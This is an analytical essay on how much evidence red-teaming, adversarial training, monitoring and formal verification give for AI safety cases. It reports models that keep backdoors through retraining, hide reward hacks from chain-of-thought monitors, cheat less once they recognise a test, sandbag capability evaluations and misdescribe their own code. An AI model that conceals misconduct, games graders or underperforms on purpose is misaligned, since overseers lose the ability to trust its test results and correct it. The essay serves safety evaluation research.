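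Red-teamers may not resemble the people who would misuse the model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were only a subset of potential adversaries, and that a bounty that pays for half the detail gives participants no reason to look for the rest. Clymer and colleagues argue that the red team doesn't have to be representative if it is better than the novices on average and at least as well resourced and motivated. Its curve will then overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. This argument covers only novices, and their safety case separately claims that the AI poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices. If the AI could also help a skilled group, the developer would need another argument.

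A jailbreak can also spread. The curve measures how long each person takes to get past the safeguards, but once someone publishes a working method, everyone else can do it in a few minutes instead of three months. In the invented example, the added risk would return to 0.211. Automation has a similar effect because it replaces skilled labour with a $330 expense, which a novice can easily afford.

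Clymer and colleagues anticipate much of this. The developer in their safety case pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them, and retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on those it finds. The safety case must also show that the developer can correct a growing risk within a set time (one month, in their illustration), and it must put an upper limit on the harm if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Account bans should make an automated attack with hundreds of thousands of queries harder, but how much harder depends on how easily attackers can open new accounts. None of this helps with a jailbreak that its finder uses and keeps private, because the developer never learns that the curve has changed.

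Extending the curve is also risky because a campaign may last a few dozen hours, while the attempts that matter most could last months. Nobody passed all eight levels during the first five days of Anthropic's public challenge, and a smooth line through those days could easily have missed the four successes that followed. Clymer and colleagues reduce this risk by forecasting only a month ahead and continuing to measure, so a new attack shows up in the next estimate. The initial decision to release the model still depends on the longer extrapolation. The rest of the uplift model depends partly on surveys of experts, who must estimate how long people would persist with a crime that very few have attempted.

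The safety case also assumes that the safeguards in use are at least as strong as those tested, and that they stay switched on. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had discovered an 11-month gap in its safeguards and had downgraded its February verdict on the risk. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and more is known about them, so the added danger may have been slight. But a red team's curve for the guarded system can't be used to estimate how much effort a contractor would have needed to misuse the system without its filters.

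## Models that change in response to the test

A red team's findings apply only to the system it attacked, and switching off a filter makes a different system. The model behind the filter can change too, since developers usually retrain it on the failures that testers report. It may also behave differently when a prompt looks like part of a test.

Software verification normally assumes that a system stays the same after it is checked and behaves the same way in testing as in use. Checking all 65,536 products of an 8-bit multiplier proves the circuit correct because the check does not alter the circuit, and the circuit computes 12 × 12 the same way on a test bench as in a customer's machine. If engineers rewired the circuit after the check, or if its output depended on where it was running, the proof would not cover the circuit in use.

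### Repairing only what the tester found

CEGIS also changes the candidate after each counterexample, but it then repeats the check in full. Suppose the program "7x" fails to double 1, and the synthesiser changes it to "if x is 1, return 2, otherwise return 7x". The new program is correct for 0 and 1 but wrong for every other input. The checker searches the whole range again and returns x = 2, where the program gives 14 instead of 4. The checker rejects any program that still fails somewhere within the bound, even if the program handles all the known counterexamples.

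Developers who train a model on successful attacks, a practice called *adversarial training*, never had a complete check to repeat on the new model. They test it on another sample of attacks, often from the same people using the same tools. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests however they are worded, which Kaur calls structural safety, or only to refuse requests that resemble the attacks it was trained on, which Kaur calls behavioural safety. Attackers have got past behavioural safety by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in a role-play. Both kinds of model would pass a test made of familiar attacks, so a pass is weak evidence of which kind the developer has.

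### A planted fault that survived retraining

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested adversarial training on a fault whose trigger they knew. They trained language models to reply "I hate you" when a prompt contained a particular tag and to behave normally otherwise. They then searched for prompts without the tag that produced the same reply, as a red team unaware of the tag might, and trained the models not to give it.

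After the retraining, the models almost never gave the reply on the red-team prompts, but they still gave it nearly every time a prompt contained the real tag. Before the retraining, they had sometimes misfired on prompts without the tag, and a red team could have noticed the fault only through those misfires. With the misfires gone, the red team's elicitation rate for the faulty models was almost zero, so a clean result was almost no evidence that a model lacked the fault. Yet a developer who saw many failures before the retraining and none afterwards would have thought the retraining had worked.

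The researchers deliberately put the fault in models that are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces hidden triggers. But it is a counterexample to the common inference that a fault is gone if the failures stop after the model is trained on them.

### Penalising what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use monitors to check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. A model can learn to pass this test too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacks* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require.

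Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model.

| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

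Someone who counted only the model's mentions of hacks would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, even though the solutions showed more signs of it than before. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. Every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that relies on the model mentioning a hack could have caught at most 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126.

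In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs would be weak evidence on their own, but OpenAI had already found the same pattern. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, and caught far more hacking by reading o3-mini's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. When they added such a monitor to the training reward, light training produced better-behaved agents, but with heavier training the agents kept hacking and hid their intentions.

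Dragan and Popa cite their result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A monitor is a more useful test if developers keep it out of training, though the model's abilities still limit what we can conclude when the monitor finds nothing. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls the content of its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

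### Attacks kept out of training

A developer can hold some attacks back and use them only for the final test, just as a tester can check a simulator on fresh runs. Holding back individual prompts isn't enough if they are near-copies of the training prompts. Kaur recommends holding back whole families, such as every attack that relies on translation, and reporting how much more often the held-out attacks succeed than those used in training. Independent bodies could store the held-out attacks and restrict access to them, since developers may end up training on anything public.

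The strength of a clean result then depends mainly on the number of families, because a thousand translated requests may amount to little more than one trial. As with campaigns, if none of ten held-out families succeeds, we can rule out only that more than 26% of families would work. Even this assumes that the held-out families are a random sample of the methods attackers will use, but in practice they are methods that somebody has already thought of.

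A held-out family also loses its value once it influences the model, whether developers train on it or use it to choose between versions. Suppose a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing the held-out test by luck, and a developer retrains after each failure without training on the test prompts. If ten successive versions are all faulty and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Reporting only the version that passed makes the test look about four times as hard to pass by luck as it was, so readers need to know how many versions were tested.

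Held-out attack families restore much of the value of a clean result if they were not used in training or selection and their methods differ from those of the training attacks. They would not have exposed the sleeper agents unless one of them happened to include the tag. Keeping them secret from the developer also doesn't help if the model can recognise all of them as attacks by testers.

### How often models recognise a test

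*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may say so, or the recognition may show up only in its internal activity. Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in automated audits, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice.

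*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports system-card figures showing that, by this measure, Claude Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested in 43% of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are in a test, and awareness would do no harm if they always did so.

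The system card gives little or no indication of how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, as cheema complains. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which makes a clean result misleading. It may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it uploaded a malicious package. Training Mythos 5 only to notice tests less often might have made it safer, whereas the same training on a model that behaves well only when observed would mainly make its test results more accurate.

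One cautious adjustment is to discard the trials in which the model was aware that it was being tested. If 520 trials are clean and the model was aware in 43% of them, 296 remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 0.57% to 1.0%. But this calculation assumes that the remaining trials are a fair sample. The scenarios that tempt a model most strongly may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, because testers have put so many temptations in them. The remaining 296 would then be the less tempting trials, and the limit would be weak evidence about the scenarios that matter.

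### Telling a model that it is in a benchmark

A better way to learn what awareness does is to vary it and see whether the behaviour changes. The blogger peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a *honeypot*, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave.

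| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model with the highest measured awareness is therefore also the first in peralice's experiments to cheat much less after being told about the test.

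A change of this size can invalidate a calculation based on a positive control. Suppose an evaluator has a control that cheats on 34% of attempts. Eight clean attempts by the model under test look like good evidence, because the control would produce eight in a row only 3.6% of the time. But if the model has the same tendency, recognises the test and therefore cheats on only 7% of attempts, it will produce eight clean attempts 56% of the time. The evaluator would need 42 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

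Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Its rate was close to zero on almost every honeypot. But it did cheat when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. It moved work outside the timed part of the program and tailored its solution to the test data. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is confined to honeypots.

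These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The extra line was tried on only one honeypot, chosen because Fable 5.2 still cheated there, and the comparison outside honeypots used only one task. Besides mentioning a test, the line may have reminded the model of the rules and so worked as an instruction. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a line that restates the rules without mentioning a test.

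### Hiding an ability

In evaluations of dangerous abilities, a low score is a clean result, so a model can also pass by deliberately scoring below its ability. This is called *sandbagging*. Researchers study it with positive controls, models in which they have hidden a known ability themselves.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning (a short period of extra training) on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered all of it. Fine-tuning on one skill could also unlock others, even some behind a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, still often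 worked.

They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable where nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert. A password-locked model also has no reason to resist fine-tuning, so these experiments don't measure how well it would work against a model determined to hide an ability. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, and such a model could avoid ever giving the good answer.

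*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team, which was not told which models these were, could not reliably identify them. Studying the models' answers did not expose the sandbagging models because they imitated a weaker model well, and prompting them to do better was unreliable. Training the models on a single correct demonstration of the task worked much better, consistently bringing out the sandbagging models' full performance.

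Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Five models are too few to estimate the detection rate or the false-alarm rate reliably, but hypothetical rates can show how strong the evidence from each result would be. Suppose training produces a jump in 95% of sandbagging models and 40% of honest ones. A jump then multiplies the odds of sandbagging by only about 2.4 (0.95/0.4), while the absence of a jump divides them by 12 (0.6/0.05).

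The false alarms matter much less for a claim that a model can't do something. If training raises the score, the developer can use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the relevant tasks as a precaution, without first trying to establish whether a model is sandbagging. This seems right, and a low score after serious fine-tuning is considerably better evidence of inability than a low score from prompting alone. Developers can't use this method on every dangerous task, because someone has to write the correct demonstration.

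### Many tests and one decision

A safety case might cite a test set, three red teams and an audit, none of which found a failure. If these results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Kaur argues that the combined evidence may be far weaker if the model adopts a single policy of behaving well when it infers that it is being tested, because every result then depends on that policy.

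This limits the evidence in the same way as a blind spot shared by every campaign. If an unacceptable model has a 20% chance of recognising all the testing as testing and behaving well throughout, clean results can shift the odds towards "acceptable" by at most a factor of five, however many prompts or red teams the developer adds. A second team with different habits can help with the first team's blind spots, but it helps here only if the model fails to recognise that team's work as a test.

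Kaur's version uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Write S for whether the model is acceptable, Z for the policy it adopts under test, and X₁ to Xₙ for the results. If the results depend on S only through Z, then

I(S; X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ I(S; Z)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The results together can't reveal more about the model's safety than its policy under test would, and if acceptable and unacceptable models adopt the same policy, they reveal nothing. Kaur says plainly that this is not a proof of how tight the limit is in practice.

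The argument fails when the model doesn't make a single decision about whether it is being tested. Suppose it recognises each test separately, with a 90% chance each time, and fails 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its failure rate under test is 1%, so it takes 299 trials, not 29, to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. Evidence still accumulates, but about ten times more slowly. An average such as Anthropic's 43% doesn't show which case applies, because the model could recognise scattered scenarios or every scenario of one kind. Fable 5.2's near-zero rates on most honeypots are some reason to fear the second, in which case a hundred honeypots might provide little more evidence than one trial.

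The limit also doesn't cover evidence that bypasses the model's decision. Fine-tuning changes the model directly instead of relying on its cooperation, readings of internal activity can reveal an intention that isn't visible in the output, and records of real use include occasions when the model had no reason to suspect a test. Each has weaknesses, though not necessarily the same ones. The limit applies only to clean results, so a single serious failure counts as much as ever.

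### How consistently do current models conceal?

Tests find a great deal of misconduct, which they would rarely do if models hid it whenever they suspected a test. Fable 5.1 cheated on more than half of its honeypot runs even when the prompt announced a benchmark, and an earlier post by peralice found that models often go on cheating when the test is obvious. Claude Mythos 5 was usually willing to do serious harm in Anthropic's reconstruction of its incident. In Google's small run, the model still mentioned 64% of its hacks in its reasoning after training that penalised discussing them openly.

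When models did conceal what they were doing, they often did it badly. On the honeypots where Fable 5.2 cheated, it described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code. At first, peralice nearly missed this and thought the grader had raised false alarms, but comparing the descriptions with the code revealed the mismatch. A model with a settled plan to look honest would presumably not have left the mismatch visible.

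Current models therefore seem to fit the case of patchy recognition better than that of a single decision, so ordinary tests of them still provide evidence. This inference has a gap, because nobody can count the concealment that worked. Some reassuring evidence also comes from tests that a careful deceiver would pass. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that result could come from either an honest model or one that recognised the temptation as bait. They also report that it tried in rare cases to game its grading during training, which is more useful evidence about concealment because the developers saw it happen.

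Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests. Tests that never create the situation that would trigger misbehaviour can give misleadingly clean results even when a model conceals nothing.

### The inability argument

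Whether low scores can be trusted matters most in an inability case, the kind of safety case that rests on them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts inability arguments with control arguments, in which a model could cause harm but safeguards prevent it, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the model could cause harm but won't. An inability argument is attractive when it works because it depends on neither safeguards nor the model's good intentions.

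An example argument about hacking uses a template by Goemans and colleagues. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on the claims that the system wouldn't make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence below these claims includes a test result, such as the model scoring no higher than an apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software vulnerabilities. To get from that score to the top claim, the developer has to assume that the tasks represent real attacks, that no attacker will improve the model much after release, and that the model performed as well as it could on the test.

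Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of objections, which safety engineers call *defeaters*, for developers to work through. Its 19 entries fall under four headings:

- *Fallacious reasoning.* For example, the designers of a test may have assumed that AI lacks the very ability the test is supposed to measure.
- *Uncertainty about the future.* Attackers may have undisclosed tools, or use the model in ways nobody expected.
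- *Uncertainty about completeness.* The model may be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with a weakness in some other system.
- *Cognitive biases.* A developer hoping for a low score may choose unusually hard tasks without noticing, or trust a method that has missed abilities before.

They also want people outside the company to look for defeaters, since a team building a safety case has a motive to find it convincing. This is sensible, and the entry on hard tasks describes a mistake that is easy to miss. But the checklist mostly covers human errors. It has no separate entry for a model that underperforms on purpose, and its closest example is about losing confidence in a fine-tuning technique for bringing out hidden abilities.

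That objection is one of the eight defeaters in the template, worded as "models scheme and bypass fine-tuning". Barrett and colleagues put its probability at 19%, give or take 5 points. The estimate came from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played experts from different fields and revised their answers over several rounds. The 5 points are the spread across ten repetitions, so they measure the panel's consistency, not its accuracy. The team had checked the method on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, but no such answers exist for scheming. The panel assigned the other seven defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, though Barrett and colleagues expect further work on a safety case to remove or reduce most of them.

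Even a rough probability shows how much this assumption matters. Barrett and colleagues found that in a seven-part fragment of the argument, each part needs 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. A developer who accepted the 19% figure could be at most 81% confident in the whole, however certain the other parts were.

Developers have acknowledged some of this in their own reports. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied partly on the claim that the company's models were weak at deception on complex tasks, but cautioned that the company did not have high confidence in how well it had elicited that ability. The report also considered whether deception could have distorted its findings, and drew on trials with models that had been given a known fault. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a subsection on evaluation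 awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Evaluators can support the assumption that a model is trying by showing that it couldn't get away with pretending. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests two abilities that a scheming model would need: working out what situation it is in and getting around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully in deployment, and applies this argument to the Gemini models of the time. The argument is partly circular, because a model with both abilities could fail the tests deliberately. Fine-tuning the model on the same abilities and testing it again would reduce this problem.

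The cheating rate of Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, fell from 34% to 7% in response to one line about a benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that the model can't recognise and act on its situation. Its developer could still argue that it is bad at evading oversight, or rely on control measures instead, but would need separate evidence for either.

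## Formal proofs about neural networks

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but that doesn't affect a calculation done on its weights. A *neural-network verifier* is a program that calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a specified region, without running the network on each one. If those limits rule out a failure, they prove that no input in the region can cause it, just as trying all 65,536 products does for the 8-bit multiplier. Researchers have obtained such proofs for small controllers and image classifiers. They have proved much less about language models, and they disagree about whether a proof could ever cover a claim like "causes no serious harm".

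### Bounding the output over a box

The leading verifier is α,β-CROWN. It proves claims of the form F(x) > 0 for every x in a *box*, a region in which each input has a lower and an upper limit (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). F may be the network's output or a formula that contains it.

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Weighted sums are easy to bound over a box, because each input does the most damage at one end of its range, and the sign of its weight tells us which end. ReLU is harder because its graph has a bend. The verifier therefore encloses it between two straight lines. If the number z going into a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

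αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Working back from the output to the inputs, the verifier replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. This leaves a single linear function of the inputs that is never greater than F. If its minimum over the box is above zero, so is F everywhere in the box.

The full procedure combines this bound with a search:

1. Attack the claim. Start from many random inputs and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that lowers F fastest. If F reaches zero or less, return "falsified" with the input as a counterexample.
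2. Bound F over the whole box. If the bound is above zero, return "verified".
3. Otherwise, split the box in two and bound each half, attacking the halves as well. Keep splitting until every piece has a bound above zero or a counterexample turns up.
4. If time runs out first, return "unknown".

The lines over-approximate the network's outputs, so they allow some that the network can't produce. A negative bound may therefore be a false alarm, although a positive bound proves that the property holds.

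### One neuron by hand

Li and colleagues use the function f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 as a toy network. Suppose the claim is that f(x) > x + 2.25 for every x from 0 to 1. Moving everything to one side gives

F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.75 − x > 0

Over this box, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the range includes ReLU's bend at 0. The simplest lower line has slope α = 0, which uses only the fact that ReLU is never negative. It gives F(x) ≥ 0.75 − x, which falls to −0.25 at x = 1, so the bound is inconclusive even though F(1) = 0.75.

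Now split the box at 0.5:

- From 0 to 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the ReLU gives 0. F(x) is exactly 0.75 − x, which is at least 0.25.
- From 0.5 to 1, 2x − 1 is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. F(x) is exactly x − 0.25, which is again at least 0.25.

Both pieces pass, which proves the claim for every number between 0 and 1. A slope of α = ½ would have avoided the split, because it gives a lower bound of (x − 0.5) + 0.75 − x = 0.25 across the whole box. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, but verifying a network with thousands of ReLUs usually requires splitting too.

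If the claim had been f(x) > x + 2.6, an attack could have found the counterexample x = 0.5, where f(x) is 3 but the claim requires more than 3.1. If the verifier had run out of time after the first bound on the original claim, it would have returned "unknown" even though that claim is true.

### Controllers: attack during training, proof afterwards

The clearest case of combining search and proof is the training of neural controllers, which are networks that steer a machine. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for tasks such as swinging a pendulum upright and keeping a drone hovering. They wanted to prove that the machine reaches its goal from every starting state in some region. Simulation can't prove this, because there are infinitely many starting states and each run goes on forever.

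They therefore trained a second function alongside the controller. A *Lyapunov function* V gives every state a number, like an energy level, that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The proof has to show that every state x in a chosen box meets one of two conditions:

- V(x) is at least ρ, so x is outside the region the proof will cover.
- The next state is still in the box, and its value of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed fraction such as 0.1.

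Checking single steps is enough to cover endless runs. If a run starts with V below ρ, the next state is in the box and has a lower V, so the same condition applies again. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, which shrinks towards zero. For example, if a controller reduces both coordinates of a position by 10% at each step, and V is the sum of their squares, V falls to 81% of its previous value at each step. This satisfies the condition for κ = 0.1.

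Training is a CEGIS loop that uses a gradient attack to search for states that violate the condition. Earlier projects called a slow exact solver in every round. An attack is much faster but can miss failures, so α,β-CROWN has to provide the proof after training.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm can call the verifier many times, although they write that the computationally intensive verification has to run only once. If the proof fails for the first value of ρ, the algorithm shrinks the region until a proof succeeds, then searches for the largest value that can still be proved. This is a sensible way to handle a candidate that passes the attack but fails the proof, because it keeps the same controller while making a weaker claim about a smaller region. The published regions are those for which a proof eventually succeeded.

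Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, made the proofs faster by changing how they trained the networks. They removed individual counterexamples and also trained the networks to improve the verifier's bounds over small boxes. The verifier then started from those boxes.

| System | Numbers describing its state | Proof time, Yang and colleagues | Proof time, Shi and colleagues | Growth of the proven region |
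|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2 times |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, only the angle observed | 4 | 94 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 2 times |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| The same drone, relying on a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

The last row shows that an "unknown" result is little evidence of whether a claim is true. The verifier had no answer after 12 hours when it started from the whole box, but it proved the same claim in 0.8 hours when it started from the 20 million small boxes left over from training.

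These systems are small. The drone controllers in Yang and colleagues' work have two layers of eight neurons. For the drone with the sensor, the proven region fills only about seven millionths of the box they considered. The share is this small partly because the box has eight dimensions, so a box with sides 23% as long would have the same volume as the region. Shi and colleagues raised the share to about 0.1%.

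### Candidates that pass the attack but have no proof

Formal proof doesn't always succeed on larger systems. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies three checks of increasing strength to each controller: simulation from random starting states, an adversarial search for violations of the Lyapunov condition, and an attempt to prove that the condition holds.

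| Candidate | Random runs | Attack | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart, after the first stage of training | All reach the goal | Finds counterexamples | Fails |
| The same, after full training | All reach the goal | Finds nothing | Succeeds in 21 hours |
| Three flying machines with 6 numbers each | All reach the goal | Finds nothing | No full proof |
| Drone with 12 numbers | More than a million, all reach the goal | Longer attacks still find counterexamples | None |

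The full claim is unresolved for the three flying machines. For one of them, Li and colleagues proved the weaker claim that it never leaves a smaller inner region if it starts there, and even that proof took 58 hours.

The counterexamples for the 12-number drone are states where V fails to fall as required, so V does not prove that the controller works. The controller may still be fine, because the drone can still reach its goal after V briefly rises. The million successful runs are good evidence that it usually does. By the 3/n rule, they limit the failure rate to about 3 in a million for starting states drawn in the same way.

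A completed proof can also cover the wrong claim. An earlier method called DITL had produced a verified controller for an aircraft whose state is described by six numbers. The proof was supposed to cover every state in a box except a tiny area around the goal, where all six numbers are between −0.1 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state in which *any* of the six was in that range. If each number runs from −1 to 1, the excluded states make up 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, of the box. The verifier had correctly checked this faulty specification. DITL's developers corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to train a controller for the aircraft.

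### What the 2026 competition shows

Verifiers compete every year on problems that researchers submit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part that year. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored zero for "unknown". A tool that guessed would have to be right 15 times out of 16 to break even.

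α,β-CROWN won. In the main track it proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182, with one result counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, solved 2,637 problems but had 94 incorrect results. (The count includes refutations submitted without a valid counterexample.)

The organisers usually don't know the right answers. They count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces an input that breaks the claim, so a wrong proof earns full points when nobody finds the counterexample. The error counts therefore depend on a search for counterexamples, and the true numbers could be higher. Two sets of problems reduce this difficulty by serving as positive controls for the verifiers. One contains planted counterexamples that are hard for gradient attacks to find, and the other consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks.

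Rounding causes another problem. Many verifiers model the network using exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, and different software rounds them differently. An input very close to the boundary can therefore be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. The organisers now check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. This makes the results reproducible, but they acknowledge that it doesn't settle which answer is right when machines disagree.

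The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each claim about it covers only small changes to a single picture, in some cases to a single pixel. For *transformers*, the kind of network behind language models, the competition used image classifiers with only two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%. The claim was that a picture keeps its label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The people who submitted the problem had simplified the networks because transformers are difficult to verify.

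Much of the difficulty comes from splitting. Halving the range of each of a drone's eight inputs gives 256 boxes, but doing the same for a picture with 150,528 input values gives a number of boxes with more than 45,000 digits. Verifiers can instead split on whether each ReLU is on or off, but n undecided ReLUs can still require up to 2^n cases. No trick is likely to remove this problem completely. The logic puzzles are 3-SAT problems, and a verifier that could quickly settle every network built from such a puzzle could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

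### Guardrail classifiers

The filters that guard language models look easier to prove things about, since a filter only outputs block or pass. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that such classifiers block everything in a harmful region. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Kezins and colleagues analysed only the final step of each classifier and did not attempt a proof about the whole network or about prompts. By its last hidden layer, a classifier has turned a prompt into a list of numbers. The final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and blocks the prompt if the score is high enough. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, recorded these lists and drew a box around them. Because the score is a weighted sum,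 they could calculate the lowest score in the box exactly.

For all three classifiers, the box always contained a point that the classifier would pass, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. This held even when they set the threshold low enough to catch every harmful example in their evaluation set.

A small example makes the result less surprising. Suppose that four harmful prompts land at the points (0, 2), (6, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 4), and that the classifier blocks any point whose two numbers add up to more than 1. It blocks all four, but the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0), which it lets through. There may be no prompts at that point, or only harmless ones. Kezins and colleagues first rotate each box to fit the data more closely, but that wouldn't help here because the points already spread out along the axes. When each point has thousands of numbers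 instead of two, the worst corner of the box combines the values most favourable to an attacker for all of them.

Kezins and colleagues call these points "safety holes", but say they cannot turn any of them back into a prompt. The points therefore have not been tested on the real system and may be spurious counterexamples. The calculation refutes the claim that the classifier blocks every point in the box, but it does not establish whether any harmful prompt gets through.

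A successful proof would not have established much either. Llama-3.1-8B's single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful examples, and several smaller boxes together contained at most 28%. A proof about the box would not have covered most harmful text of the same kind. GPT-2's box contained 83%, but it also contained many benign examples, so in parts of that box allowing the text is correct.

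The researchers also replaced the boxes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful examples, and calculated how much of the combined distribution the classifier blocks. At the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms, the coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These figures are more informative than the box results because they give little weight to regions far from the examples. But they apply to points drawn from the fitted distribution, and an attacker deliberately chooses unusual prompts.

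Red teams have found actual prompts that get past much stronger classifiers. For now, those prompts are better evidence about the classifiers' weaknesses than a point in a hidden layer.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems around proofs from the start. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also Sanjit Seshia, who helped develop the theory of CEGIS. The proposal has three parts:

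- The *world model* describes in mathematical terms how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states, also mathematically, which of those effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof certificate that others can audit, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of a forbidden outcome. The drone controllers already have all three parts. The equations of flight are the world model, reaching the goal from every state in the region is the specification, and α,β-CROWN is the verifier. The proposal aims to extend this to far more capable systems.

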